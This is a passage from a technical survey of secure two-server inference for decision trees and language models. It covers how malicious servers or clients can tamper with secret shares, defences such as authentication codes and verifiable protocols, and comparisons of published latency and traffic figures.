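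That doesn't make an attack on them practical. The group estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the cost also depends heavily on the modulus, the amount of noise and the rank. Homomorphic encryption uses very different values for these, so the estimate for the standards can't be applied to it directly.

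Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring learning with errors could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

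Structure has weakened homomorphic encryption before. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the first fully homomorphic scheme, published by Craig Gentry in 2009, is vulnerable to a fast quantum attack when it uses the standard choice of polynomials. Classical attacks may also be a concern. Anthropic reported no better classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time.

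If a hospital's records must stay private for decades, the main concern is that a server could store encrypted triple shares now and decrypt them later. The hospital could instead use triples supplied by a dealer, or generated with oblivious transfer that doesn't rely on structured lattices or elliptic curves. The online protocol would stay the same, because it works with triples from any source.

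## What happens when a server or a client breaks the rules?

Good triples don't protect a patient from a server that misuses them. Suppose that a tree answers 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, and that a patient's true answer is 1. With arithmetic modulo 16, one server can reverse it:

- If both servers are honest, the patient computes $12 + 5 = 17$, which is 1, or high risk.
- If server 0 adds 15 to its share, the patient computes $(12 + 15) + 5 = 32$, which is 0, or low risk.

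The patient can't detect this, because the altered share looks as random as the correct one. Server 0 doesn't know the correct answer or the altered one, but it knows the exact difference between them. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in two-server private information retrieval, where the client accepts a database entry plus whatever offset a server has added.

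A server can also tamper in the middle of a calculation. In a multiplication, the servers open $d = x - a$. If server 0 adds $\delta$ to the share it sends and both servers use the altered $d$, they compute

$$c + (d+\delta)b + ea + (d+\delta)e = (x+\delta)y.$$

Server 0 has changed $x$ by an amount of its choice without knowing $x$. If $x$ is a shared bit, adding 1 modulo 2 always flips it. In the small tree from the earlier section, the patient's path goes right at the root and ends at a prediction of 6. If a server flips the comparison result at the root, the path goes left and ends at 4, which is equally plausible.

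### Privacy, integrity and accuracy

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system for a client and a model owner, separates three aims. Privacy means a cheating server can't learn the client's data. Integrity means the client can detect a departure from the protocol. Accuracy means the model is as good as its owner claims. A system can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

Additive sharing protects privacy fairly well. In the multiplication above, the cheating server still sees only masked numbers. *Mostree* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2023), which presents a three-party tree protocol, likewise reports that most of its semi-honest components already kept data private from a cheating party, so the protocol mainly needed added checks for correctness.

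The client's reaction can still reveal the answer. If the patient's true answer had been 0, adding 15 would have produced 15, which means nothing in a yes-or-no test. The patient would probably repeat the query, and a server that noticed this would learn that the answer was 0. Cryptographers call this selective failure. Chen and colleagues show that in some client–server protocols, a server can steal the client's input while still returning answers that look correct.

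Integrity doesn't ensure accuracy, because servers can correctly run an inaccurate model. In Conan, the model owner first commits to the model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that this model reaches the promised accuracy on test data chosen by the client. The proof reveals nothing except that this claim is true. Later predictions must use the committed model. A provider could do the same before outsourcing a model, but it would also have to prove that the uploaded shares add up to the committed weights.

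### When the client cheats

Most work on cheating clients concerns the client–server setting. The model owner is usually one company with a reputation to protect, while its clients are numerous, have different motives and can stay anonymous. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can recover a model's weights from many semi-honest protocols with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's answers.

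The weakness affects protocols in which the client holds a share of every layer's output, such as Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN and CrypTFlow2. The owner can't tell whether the client has altered its share before the next layer, so a client can change the calculation partway through the network and learn more from the final answer than an honest client would. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, this attack recovers the weights exactly, and the work it takes depends on the number of weights, not on the depth of the network.

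The Muse defence adds checks to Delphi so that the owner can detect altered shares. Its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of a comparable semi-honest protocol, and most of the extra work is in preprocessing. Its successor, *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), makes the checks on activation functions much more efficient.

*CRISP*, which Fang, Zheng and Gu presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, replaces SIMC's garbled circuits with function secret sharing, so each activation function and its checks take one online round. For the linear layers, it uses encryption that works on complex numbers, so a single operation can process both a value and its check. CRISP reduces total traffic by up to 94% and delay by up to 43% compared with SIMC. Fang and colleagues also warn that SIMC could reveal intermediate values if programmers combined it with certain optimisations,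 such as reusable garbled circuits.

### Does outsourcing remove this route to the model?

An outsourced client acting alone cannot alter intermediate values, because it never holds a share of them. It only uploads its input and collects an answer.

The attack becomes possible again if the client works with one of the servers. That server can shift its share of every layer's output, and the client can see the effect on the answer. These are the two abilities that the malicious client in *Muse* needed. The earlier semi-honest definition doesn't cover this case. Outsourcing still limits the attack to clients with help from one of the two servers, whereas any client could try it in the client–server setting.

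Outsourcing also makes it harder to carry out the cruder theft that Sperling and Kulkarni described. With additive sharing, a server acting alone would achieve nothing by sending its share of a weight in place of its share of the prediction, because the client would add it to the other server's share of the real prediction and get a random number.

The answers still leak information. Chen and colleagues state that attacks that reconstruct a model from its predictions are outside the scope of all protocols of this kind. The threshold search described earlier is one such attack.

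Answers can also reveal whose records the provider used for training. *SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's confidence scores to guess whether a record was in the training data. Secure protocols slightly change these scores because they approximate some functions, but the changes didn't protect the records. Across four secure inference protocols, the attacks reached an accuracy of up to 99% on one dataset, and on another the protected model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one.

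SIGuard runs on three servers and adds noise to the shared scores before the client sees them, without changing the most likely class. This reduces the attacks to about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The number of steps needed to find suitable noise differed between training records and other records, so a server colluding with a client could learn something by counting the steps. SIGuard therefore fixes the number of steps for every query.

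### Authentication codes

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a check value that only someone with a secret key can calculate. In the simplest version for shared numbers, the key is a random number $A$ and the check value for $v$ is $w = A \cdot v$. The servers hold shares of both $v$ and $w$. If the client knows $A$, it can add up the shares and test whether $A \cdot v = w$.

Suppose that the arithmetic is modulo 17, the prediction is 6 and the key is 5, so that $w = 30$, or 13:

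| | Shares of $v$ | $v$ | Shares of $w$ | $w$ | $5v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest servers | 10 and 13 | 6 | 4 and 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Server 0 adds 3 to its share of $v$ | 13 and 13 | 9 | 4 and 9 | 13 | 11 |

The client sees that 11 is not 13 and rejects the answer. To pass the test, server 0 would also have to add $5 \cdot 3 = 15$ to its share of $w$. It doesn't know that the key is 5, and each of the 17 possible keys would require a different change, so it has one chance in 17 of guessing correctly. Real systems use much larger numbers.

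The example uses a prime modulus because a server could cheat more easily with a power of two. Modulo 16, for instance, a server could add 8 to $v$. The matching change to $w$ would be $8A$, which is 0 if $A$ is even and 8 if $A$ is odd, so the server would guess it correctly half the time. The protocols in earlier sections calculate modulo a power of two, so they need extra bits or a different modulus before they can use such codes safely.

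Servers can also check each other during the calculation. To do this, they hold only shares of $A$, and every shared number comes with shares of its code. When the servers add two numbers, they also add the codes, which takes no messages. When they open a number $d$, each server calculates its share of $A \cdot d$ from the code and subtracts $d$ times its share of $A$. The two results must add up to 0. Each server must commit to its result before seeing the other's, or it could choose one that makes the sum 0. If the test fails, the honest server stops, so a cheating server can still prevent the patient from getting an answer but can't pass off a false one.

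When computation is outsourced in this scheme, the servers supply the shares of the patient's input, so one of them can change the input before any code protects it. A client computing on its own input wouldn't face this risk. Garg, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Outsourcing Private Machine Learning via Lightweight Secure Arithmetic Computation* that a small, carefully chosen change can alter a network's prediction. To detect such changes, they have clients attach codes to their inputs before uploading them. Along with the prediction, the servers then compute a flag that shows whether the inputs still match their codes.

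### A tree protocol in which the servers never talk

PVODTE, published by Li and Zhang in March 2026, lets the client check the answer and removes all messages between the servers. Li and Zhang say that earlier two-server protocols for outsourced decision trees offered no security against malicious servers.

Li and Zhang's protocol uses homomorphic secret sharing, in which inputs are ciphertexts that both servers hold and intermediate results are shares. A server can multiply a ciphertext by a share without sending a message, but it can't multiply two shares. Li and Zhang therefore had to write the tree evaluation so that every product has a ciphertext as one of its factors.

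**Selecting the measurements.** The provider encrypts the binary matrix that records which measurement each node tests, and each client downloads it once. The client then selects the measurements itself, one bit at a time, without learning which ones it has selected. In the small tree, the measurements are 3, 7, 2 and 5, and the root's row encrypts $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. To get the lowest bit, the client adds the encrypted entries for the odd measurements, 3, 7 and 5. These are 0, 0 and 1, so the sum is an encrypted 1. The same method gives an encrypted 0 for the next bit and an encrypted 1 for the highest. Together these bits are 101, or 5, the patient's blood pressure.

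The client does the selection because it knows its own measurements and so needs only additions. If the servers did it, the selected bits would be shares, but the comparison needs ciphertexts. The provider can later change thresholds and predictions without sending clients a new matrix, as long as each node still tests the same measurement.

**Comparing.** The servers work upwards from the lowest bit. Let $c$ be 1 if the measurement exceeds the threshold as far as the lower bits show, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the next bits of the measurement and the threshold. The new result is

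$$c' = c - c(\alpha+\beta) + (2c-1)\alpha\beta + \alpha.$$

If the two bits are equal, $c$ stays the same. If they differ, $c$ becomes 1 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0 when $\beta = 1$. For a weight of 3 (011) and a threshold of 2 (010), the lowest bits differ and set $c$ to 1. The bits in the other two positions are equal, so $c$ stays 1, which means the weight exceeds the threshold.

For $t$-bit numbers, this takes $4t - 2$ multiplications. Like the ripple-carry adder, it must process the bits one after another, but this causes no network delay because each server works alone.

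The servers add up the costs along each path and return a masked, shuffled list of all the leaves, as the hospital does in the 2017 protocol by Tai et al. The client then looks for the leaf whose path cost is 0.

To make the answer verifiable, the client draws a new key $A$ for each query, encrypts it, and sends it to both servers. For every leaf, the servers multiply the encrypted key by their shares of the masked prediction $v$, which gives them shares of $w = A \cdot v$. The client then checks, as described above, whether $A \cdot v = w$.

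Li and Zhang compare this with a fully malicious-secure version of homomorphic secret sharing, in which every intermediate value carries its own code, doubling its length. That version also requires all clients to know the same key, so a server that obtained it from one client could deceive the others. PVODTE takes about half as long. For the tree of depth 17, generating the results takes 670 seconds instead of 1,352, and the comparison algorithm takes 2.1 seconds instead of 4.3. Compared with the semi-honest version of PVODTE, the check adds only 3% to 4% to the servers' running time.

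The security proof assumes that one server is corrupted and that the provider and the client are semi-honest. The assumption about the client matters because the client performs the selection. A dishonest client could make up a different value for every node, even where several nodes test the same measurement. It could then choose the evaluation's path through the tree and learn thresholds more easily than an honest client could.

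Part of the proof also looks weaker than Li and Zhang suggest. They argue that to make a wrong leaf's cost look like 0, a server would have to guess a random number. But both servers know the random factors that mask the costs, and the costs are small whole numbers. In the small tree, two of the four leaves have a cost of 1. A server that correctly guesses that a leaf's cost is 1 can subtract the known factor from its share and produce a false 0. The prediction at that leaf still contains a mask that the server can't remove without knowing $A$, so the number that passes the client's test would be meaningless. The client can protect itself by also rejecting any number that isn't a possible prediction.

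Collusion between one server and a client is more serious. Because the servers know all the masks, the two could unmask the client's list and read the prediction at every leaf after a single query.

Detecting errors takes less work with three servers than with two. In the replicated sharing that Mostree uses, two parties hold a copy of each share, so an honest party can often detect a false share. Two servers with additive shares have no copies to compare. Mostree tolerates one cheating party in three and needs about four times the online traffic and computation of a leading semi-honest protocol.

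### Correct answers even if both servers collude

Authentication codes fail if the two servers combine what they hold, because they can then work out the key or the data it protects. Garg and colleagues designed a model of outsourcing in which the inputs stay private as long as one server is honest. If both servers collude, they can read the inputs, but they still can't give the client a false answer without being caught.

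Each client publishes a hash of its input, which fixes the input without revealing it. The servers must then prove that their result follows from the hashed inputs. To make this practical, the two servers jointly simulate a calculation by a larger group of imaginary parties. As proof, they reveal the complete records of a few parties chosen at random. A false result would leave contradictions in the records, which the random selection would probably expose. The revealed records are too few to disclose the inputs.

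Garg and colleagues implemented only the basic version, which needs one honest server for correctness too. They tested it on a network with two layers of 20 neurons that predicted whether someone had used LSD, based on personality traits and other drug use. The network was right 86% of the time. It was small and its activation function was the square of the input, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle a large network or ReLU. *Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar guarantee with homomorphic secret sharing and has short proofs that anyone can check.

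### Mixing in questions with known answers

Fusion, by Dong and colleagues, lets a client test a server by mixing checks into its queries. A client with $R$ queries makes $B$ copies of each and adds $T$ public records with known labels. It then shuffles everything and runs a semi-honest protocol on the whole batch. The client accepts the results only if the model labels enough of the public records correctly and all copies of each query get the same answer.

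To falsify one answer without being noticed, the server must pick exactly the $B$ positions that hold copies of the same query. There are $R$ such groups among all possible choices of $B$ positions, so its chance of success is

$$R \Big/ \binom{RB+T}{B}.$$

Dong and colleagues prove that falsifying more queries doesn't improve these odds as long as $T$ is at least $B$. With 32 queries, seven copies of each and 100 public records, the chance is about one in two trillion. But the client needs 324 predictions, or about ten per query. A patient with a single query would need far more than ten, so the method suits a clinic that sends large batches.

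Fusion was still 48 times faster than LevioSA, the general protocol that Dong and colleagues compared it with, and used 31 times less communication. LevioSA protects against malicious parties throughout but, unlike Fusion, doesn't test the model's quality.

Fusion assumes a client and a server that owns the model, but its method should transfer to two servers that don't collude. Neither server sees the inputs or the answers, so neither can tell a copy from a public record. The client must split each copy into fresh shares, since identical shares would reveal which inputs are copies. It should also compare predicted classes instead of exact scores, because local truncation can make the last digit differ between two honest runs. If the servers colluded, they could recover the whole batch, find the copies and falsify their answers consistently.

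The public records would test the provider as well as the servers, which PVODTE's check can't do. But a model could do well on public records and badly on the kind of patient a particular clinic treats. Fusion's checks also cover only results, so they wouldn't catch a server that deviates from the protocol to steal data while returning correct answers.

### Function secret sharing with cheating servers

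In protocols based on function secret sharing, a server can open a false masked number or misreport the value of its key. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) addressed this for private inference by adding authentication to the comparison keys. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a more compact type of key in *LightShark*. For BERT-base, they report 66.7% less communication than SHARK, and their system runs 1.5 to 2.7 times faster.

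Xue and colleagues modelled a dealer-based system like Shark and estimated that it needs 37.6 gigabytes of preprocessing material for one BERT-base query, compared with 17.1 gigabytes for a semi-honest system. Delivering that material takes 37.6 of the query's 43.9 seconds on a fast local network.

A design from October 2026 puts a small protected module next to the graphics processor in each server. The module generates the keys where the server uses them, so nobody has to deliver them. Since it produced the random numbers, it can also check what the rest of the server does with them. The design assumes that the operating system and graphics processor may be malicious, and the module releases a result only after the checks pass.

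A server could try to submit correct data for checking and then swap in different data. To prevent this, the module stores the exact data before it draws the random numbers for the test, and uses only the stored copy afterwards. It also records which one-time material it has used, so a server can't make it reuse an old mask.

Xue and colleagues estimate that a BERT-base query would take 3.8 seconds, about 2.7 times as long as with semi-honest hardware of the same kind. These figures come from a performance model based on an earlier accelerator design, not measurements on a finished chip. The design also gives up some of the protection that secret sharing offers. Each module holds both the masks and the masked numbers, so an attacker who broke into one module could read the values the masks are meant to hide.

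## What do the measurements show about delay, traffic and computation?

Xue and colleagues could estimate the speed of an unbuilt chip because the delay of a two-server protocol is close to a sum of three parts. Pentyala and colleagues use the same sum for their drug-binding system:

$$T \approx T_{\text{comp}} + R\,\tau + \frac{S}{B}.$$

$T_{\text{comp}}$ is the time the servers spend calculating, $R$ is the number of rounds, $\tau$ is the network delay per round, $S$ is the amount of data to send and $B$ is the bandwidth. Zheng and colleagues used a link between London and Virginia with a delay of 75.4 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 161 megabits per second. The delay for each round was therefore as long as the time needed to send 1.5 megabytes.

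The sum is only approximate. Servers that calculate while data is on its way finish sooner, and servers that take turns sending finish later.

### Decision trees between London and Virginia

Zheng and colleagues timed their 2020 protocol and its 2021 successor on two rented Amazon machines. The two versions differ mainly in the number of rounds, so comparing them is a good test of the formula. For the older adder, the formula gives 9.43 seconds for 125 rounds at 75.4 milliseconds each, and the smallest tree took 9.38 seconds. For the look-ahead adder, it gives 0.528 seconds for seven rounds, and the measured time was 0.529 seconds.

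The times barely change between a decision tree of depth 3, with seven decision nodes, and one of depth 8, with 255. This confirms that all the nodes share the same communication rounds.

| Depth | Input values | Selecting inputs, 2020 → 2021 | Comparing, 2020 → 2021 | Finding the leaf, both | Total, 2020 → 2021 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.15 → 0.53 s | 9.38 → 0.53 s | 0.15 s | 9.7 → 1.2 s | 8.0 |
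| 4 | 15 | 0.16 → 0.53 s | 9.45 → 0.53 s | 0.31 s | 9.9 → 1.4 s | 7.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.17 → 0.53 s | 9.46 → 0.53 s | 0.38 s | 10.0 → 1.4 s | 6.9 |
| 13 | 13 | 0.39 → 0.91 s | 10.03 → 1.74 s | 0.69 s | 11.1 → 3.3 s | 3.3 |
| 17 | 57 | 19.4 → 21.0 s | 11.7 → 4.3 s | 1.8 s | 32.8 → 27.1 s | 1.2 |

The advertised eightfold speed-up applies only to the smallest tree. At depth 17, selecting the input values takes 21 of the 27 seconds, and a faster adder can't shorten that step.

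The whole speed-up comes from the adder. The new input selection method slows every query, by about 0.4 seconds for small trees and 1.6 seconds for the largest. Based on the times of the separate phases, a query using the old selection method with the new adder would take about 0.8 seconds at depth 3 and 25.4 seconds at depth 17.

In return for the slower selection, the provider's upload for the largest tree falls from 118 megabytes to 6, and its preparation time falls from 620 milliseconds to 34. Across all the trees, the provider sends about a seventh as much data on average. Traffic between the servers rises by a factor of 1.9 on average.

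The smaller upload saves the provider work once per tree, but it adds selection time for the servers and the waiting client on every query. On a connection of 161 megabits per second, it would save the provider about 5.6 seconds, and the extra selection time exceeds that saving after four queries. The smaller upload therefore suits a provider that often uploads new trees better than one whose tree stays the same for months.

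Network delay explains less than half of the 21 seconds. Each server sends about 60 megabytes of masked entries, which takes three seconds at the measured bandwidth. The rest is probably calculation and time lost because the servers take turns. The comparisons at depth 17 also took longer than the formula predicts. They needed 4.3 seconds, of which their rounds account for 0.5 and their data for 0.3. If the program sends each bit as a whole byte, the data would take 2.4 seconds.

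For a fixed tree, reusing a masked copy of the old binary matrix, as suggested earlier, would reduce selection to about one round and a local matrix product per query. The total time at depth 17 could fall from 27 seconds to six or seven, depending on how fast the servers compute that product. This estimate leaves out the new preprocessing material that each query needs.

The waiting time could also be shorter. A signal in optical fibre takes roughly 30 milliseconds to get from London to Virginia, so 75.4 milliseconds is probably the time for a message and its reply. When two servers open a masked number, neither needs the other's message before sending its own, so both could send at once and a round would take about half as long.

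### No messages between servers, but hours of calculation

PVODTE removes the delay between the servers because they never exchange messages. Li and Zhang compared it with their own implementation of the 2021 protocol. They used four trees with the same depths and numbers of input values as trees in the earlier tests, and added a tree of depth 20 with 784 input values.

| Depth | PVODTE, any network | 2021 protocol rebuilt by Li and Zhang, local network | The same, long-distance network | Original times from Zheng and colleagues, London–Virginia |
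|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 s | 0.083 s | 3.44 s | 1.21 s |
| 8 | 37.6 s | 0.102 s | 66.6 s | 1.45 s |
| 13 | 1,200 s | 1.80 s | 2,540 s | 3.34 s |
| 17 | 19,200 s | 31.2 s | 45,900 s | 27.1 s |
| 20 | 154,000 s | 271 s | 398,000 s | Not tested |

On a local network, PVODTE is 28 times slower than the rebuilt protocol for the smallest tree and about 600 times slower at depth 17. PVODTE's arithmetic uses a 3,072-bit modulus. One multiplication takes about 81 milliseconds, and comparing two ten-bit numbers takes 38 multiplications. At depth 17, each server works for more than five hours on a single prediction, for a total of nearly 11 machine-hours.

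The client also sends much more data. For the depth-17 tree, it uploads about four gigabytes to each server, which takes about 1,060 seconds at 58 megabits per second, the median upload speed that Li and Zhang assume. In the 2021 protocol, the client sends and receives less than a kilobyte.

A PVODTE client must also download the encrypted matrix before its first query. For a tree of depth 17, the matrix is 22.4 gigabytes and takes more than four days to encrypt and 26 minutes to download at 112 megabits per second. For a tree of depth 20, the download would be about 2.5 terabytes, although Li and Zhang include that tree only as a stress test.

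The reported total traffic is up to 20 times lower than the 2021 protocol's. That figure is for depth 20 and counts the client's upload once, although both servers receive it. Counting both copies reduces the advantage from 20 times to about 10 at depth 20, and from 2.3 times to 1.1 at depth 17.

### Why did 27 seconds become 45,900?

Zheng and colleagues measured 27 seconds for a tree of depth 17 with 57 input values. Li and Zhang report almost 13 hours for the same protocol and tree size, about 1,700 times as long. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

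| | Zheng and colleagues | Li and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Two Amazon t3.xlarge instances | One workstation |
| Network | Real link, 75.4 ms, 161 Mbit/s | Simulated link, 160 ms, 135 Mbit/s |
| Length of shares | 64 bits | 128 bits |
| Oblivious transfer | Fast extension from the libOTe library | RSA encryption for every transfer |

Li and Zhang say they chose RSA because the 2021 paper gives no details of its oblivious transfer, but that paper names the library and the protocol. RSA adds a lot of computation and data, but it can't explain the gap, because the rebuilt protocol takes only 31 seconds on a local network with the same RSA transfers.

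The number of rounds fits much better. The long-distance times follow a simple formula for a tree of depth $d$:

$$T \approx \frac{2^d}{16}\,(18+d)\times 0.16\text{ s}.$$

It gives 66.6 seconds at depth 8, 2,540 at depth 13 and 45,875 at depth 17. At depth 3, where the whole tree fits into one batch, 21 rounds take 3.36 seconds, and adding the local running time gives the reported 3.44. The 2020 protocol, which they also rebuilt, fits the same pattern with 254 rounds per batch.

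The published times suggest that the program handles 16 nodes at a time and waits through a full set of rounds before starting the next 16, though Li and Zhang do not state this. PVODTE's own times also fit batches of 16, at a little over two seconds per comparison, so the program may give one node to each of 16 processor threads. That is a sensible way to divide heavy calculations, but it makes a protocol based on secret sharing wait 8,192 times for rounds that all the nodes could share.

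With all the nodes in one batch, the rounds at depth 17 would take 5.6 seconds. Traffic would then become the main source of delay. Li and Zhang count nine gigabytes between the servers, which would take up to nine minutes to send at 135 megabits per second. About 5.7 gigabytes of this is consistent with sending every masked input value as an RSA ciphertext. Most of the rest comes from the comparisons. Li and Zhang calculate the traffic for each single-bit multiplication as if the servers exchanged full 128-bit numbers, which raises the estimate for one comparison from about 190 bytes to 24 kilobytes.

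The reported times also don't seem to include all of this traffic. At depth 20, the servers would exchange 644 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit link would take 43 minutes even with both directions fully used, but the reported time on the local network is 271 seconds.

PVODTE's reported 2.4-fold advantage at depth 17 depends on how the test program batches the nodes. A fully batched version of the rebuilt protocol should finish in about ten minutes, even with its large messages, compared with five hours for PVODTE.

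For the smallest tree, batching makes no difference, and PVODTE is faster over a long distance, taking 2.33 seconds against 3.44 for the 2021 protocol. It also lets the client check the answer, which the 2021 protocol doesn't. Li and Zhang put the break-even point at a round-trip time of about 80 milliseconds, slightly more than the delay between London and Virginia. For larger trees, better batching would raise that point much higher.

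### Language models on fast and slow networks

The online times and traffic below come from the same tests of *FuseFSS* and Sigma as the key sizes given earlier. Those tests used public weights and one query of 128 tokens. The times exclude generating and delivering the keys. The network times are projections based on an assumed delay and bandwidth.

| Model | Measured online time, Sigma → *FuseFSS* | Online traffic | Projected, local network | Projected, wide-area network |
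|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.064 → 0.043 s | 0.021 → 0.018 GB | Not given | Not given |
| BERT-base | 1.61 → 1.15 s | 1.06 → 0.89 GB | 3.99 → 3.36 s | 11.12 → 9.94 s |
| BERT-large | 4.03 → 3.00 s | 2.83 → 2.38 GB | 10.18 → 8.45 s | 26.58 → 23.39 s |
| GPT-2 | 1.42 → 1.07 s | 0.89 → 0.78 GB | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-Neo | 6.33 → 5.12 s | 4.33 → 3.92 GB | Not given | Not given |

For BERT-base, *FuseFSS* was 1.4 times faster than Sigma in the measured test, but is projected to be only 1.19 times faster on a local network and 1.12 times faster on a wide-area network. It mainly reduces computation and some traffic, so its advantage shrinks when the servers spend most of their time waiting.

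Much of the gain comes from softmax, the step that turns a language model's scores into proportions. For BERT-base, the time spent on its exponentials and divisions falls from 223 milliseconds to 49. The time spent finding the largest score falls only from 93 milliseconds to 77, and now makes up almost half of the softmax time.

The wide-area projection assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 400 megabytes per second, which two data centres in the same region might achieve but servers in London and Virginia would not.

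The two projections for BERT-base differ only in their network terms, which implies roughly 1,100 to 1,500 rounds for *FuseFSS*, depending on how the paper counts traffic. On the London–Virginia link, those rounds would take about 80 to 110 seconds, and sending the data would take another 45 seconds or more. A query that takes about one second on neighbouring graphics cards would therefore take two to three minutes across the Atlantic. These times are calculated, but they fit the general pattern in another set of figures.

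Xue and colleagues use a delay of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 70 megabytes per second for their long-distance case. Their formula reproduces the figures for an earlier chip design that assumes semi-honest servers:

| Model | Local network | Long-distance network | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.73 s | 18.0 s | 25 times |
| BERT | 1.42 s | 46.4 s | 33 times |
| GPT-Neo | 5.93 s | 101 s | 17 times |
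| LLaMA | 18.0 s | 193 s | 11 times |

Query time at first grows more slowly than input length. When a BERT-base query grows from 32 to 128 tokens, the time *FuseFSS* takes roughly doubles, from 0.55 to 1.15 seconds. Traffic grows fivefold, because a transformer compares every token with every other. At 512 tokens, the query takes 5.3 seconds and traffic reaches 6.3 gigabytes.

Models that write text normally run once for every new token. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) tested two general frameworks on a fast network with a one-millisecond delay and found that processing 16 tokens at once took only 1.26 to 1.77 times as long as processing one. The increase was smaller on worse networks. One of the frameworks, EzPC, needs the same number of communication rounds however many tokens it processes at once. Generating text one token at a time repeats those rounds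 for each token, so a reply of a few hundred tokens takes far longer than one pass over a text of the same length.

### Rounds against traffic in a single comparison

The best way to compare two secret numbers depends on how many comparisons can run together. *Antelope* (Liu, Li and colleagues) lists the costs of five methods for 64-bit numbers in the client–server setting. All five work on shares, so the figures should be similar between two clouds. The table adds the look-ahead adder and function secret sharing, with costs worked out in earlier sections. The times are calculated for the London–Virginia link, assuming that traffic in both directions shares its bandwidth, and they exclude computation.

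| Method | Rounds | Online bits | Preparation bits | One comparison | 131,071 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuit | 2 | 130,304 | None listed | 0.15 s | 106 s |
| CrypTFlow2 | 8 | 14,451 | None listed | 0.60 s | 12.4 s |
| Cheetah | 8 | 9,762 | None listed | 0.60 s | 8.6 s |
| ABY2.0 | 4 | 294 | 171,892 | 0.30 s | 0.54 s |
| Antelope | 5 | 170 | 26,077 | 0.38 s | 0.52 s |
| Look-ahead adder | 7 | 748 | About 48,000 with standard oblivious transfer | 0.53 s | 1.1 s |
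| Function secret sharing | 1 | 128 | About 16,000 for both keys | 0.08 s | 0.18 s |

A garbled circuit is four times faster than Cheetah for one comparison because it needs only two rounds, but twelve times slower for all the nodes of a depth-17 tree because of its traffic. Tests on a small model can therefore favor a protocol that would be slower on a large one.

The table also shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether it includes work done before a query arrives. Antelope sends 57 times fewer bits online than Cheetah, but 2.7 times more in total. Liu and colleagues report that Antelope runs ResNet50, a large image network, 29 times faster than Cheetah over a long-distance connection, counting only online time. For a service that is busy all day, total traffic matters more than online traffic.

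### The price of sharing rounds

When servers process many queries together, they go through the rounds once for the whole batch. Pentyala and colleagues measured this on a link of one gigabit per second with a delay of 0.25 milliseconds in each direction:

| Queries per batch | Time per prediction | Communication | Calculation | Time for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67.8 ms | 10.6 ms | 56.9 ms | 1.1 s |
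| 64 | 20.9 ms | 8.9 ms | 12.0 ms | 1.3 s |
| 256 | 11.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 3.0 ms | 2.9 s |
| 512 | 10.0 ms | 8.5 ms | 1.5 ms | 5.1 s |
| 1,024 | 9.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 9.7 s |

The time per prediction levels off at about 9 milliseconds. Each server sends 0.505 megabytes per prediction, and sending both servers' data over their shared test link takes about 8.1 milliseconds. A faster graphics card or a larger batch can't reduce this transfer time. Only a protocol that sends less data, or a model that needs fewer comparisons, would help.

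The last column is the batch size multiplied by the time per prediction. A drug company that screens thousands of molecules cares about the time per prediction. A patient with one query has to wait for the batch to fill up and then for the servers to process all of it, which takes five seconds with 512 queries.

The low traffic also depends on keeping only the drug secret. With the protein and the weights secret too, each server sends 41.5 megabytes per prediction. That would take a third of a second at one gigabit per second, so batching could not bring the time per prediction down to 10 milliseconds.

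### How comparable are the published figures?

Papers use "wide-area network" for very different connections. The last column below applies the delay formula to an imaginary protocol with 100 rounds and 100 megabytes of traffic, leaving out computation:

| Source | Delay per round | Bandwidth | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FuseFSS* | 4 ms | 400 MB/s | 0.65 s |
| Xue and colleagues | 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 8.4 s |
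| Zheng and colleagues | 75.4 ms | 20 MB/s | 12.5 s |
| Li and Zhang | 160 ms | 17 MB/s | 22 s |

The same protocol would appear 34 times slower in the last set-up than in the first. Only Zheng and colleagues measured the delay over a real link between distant machines, while the others simulated or calculated it.

Huang and Maeng (2026) argue in *Beyond Latency* that evaluations have often used narrow, fragmented set-ups and looked at a single measure, such as online delay for one batch size. They therefore compare the performance and cost of three approaches on the same image and language models: protocols that convert between shared numbers and shared bits, function secret sharing, and fully homomorphic encryption. They also consider how better hardware and faster networks could change which approach is best.

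The iDASH 2026 organisers ran every finalist on the same machines and the same task, which allows a rare direct comparison. For 1,000 predictions, the winning system took 9.2 seconds, the next two took about 14, and the fourth took 2,486. Teams could choose their own model and protocol, so the 270-fold difference between first and fourth reflects both design and programming.

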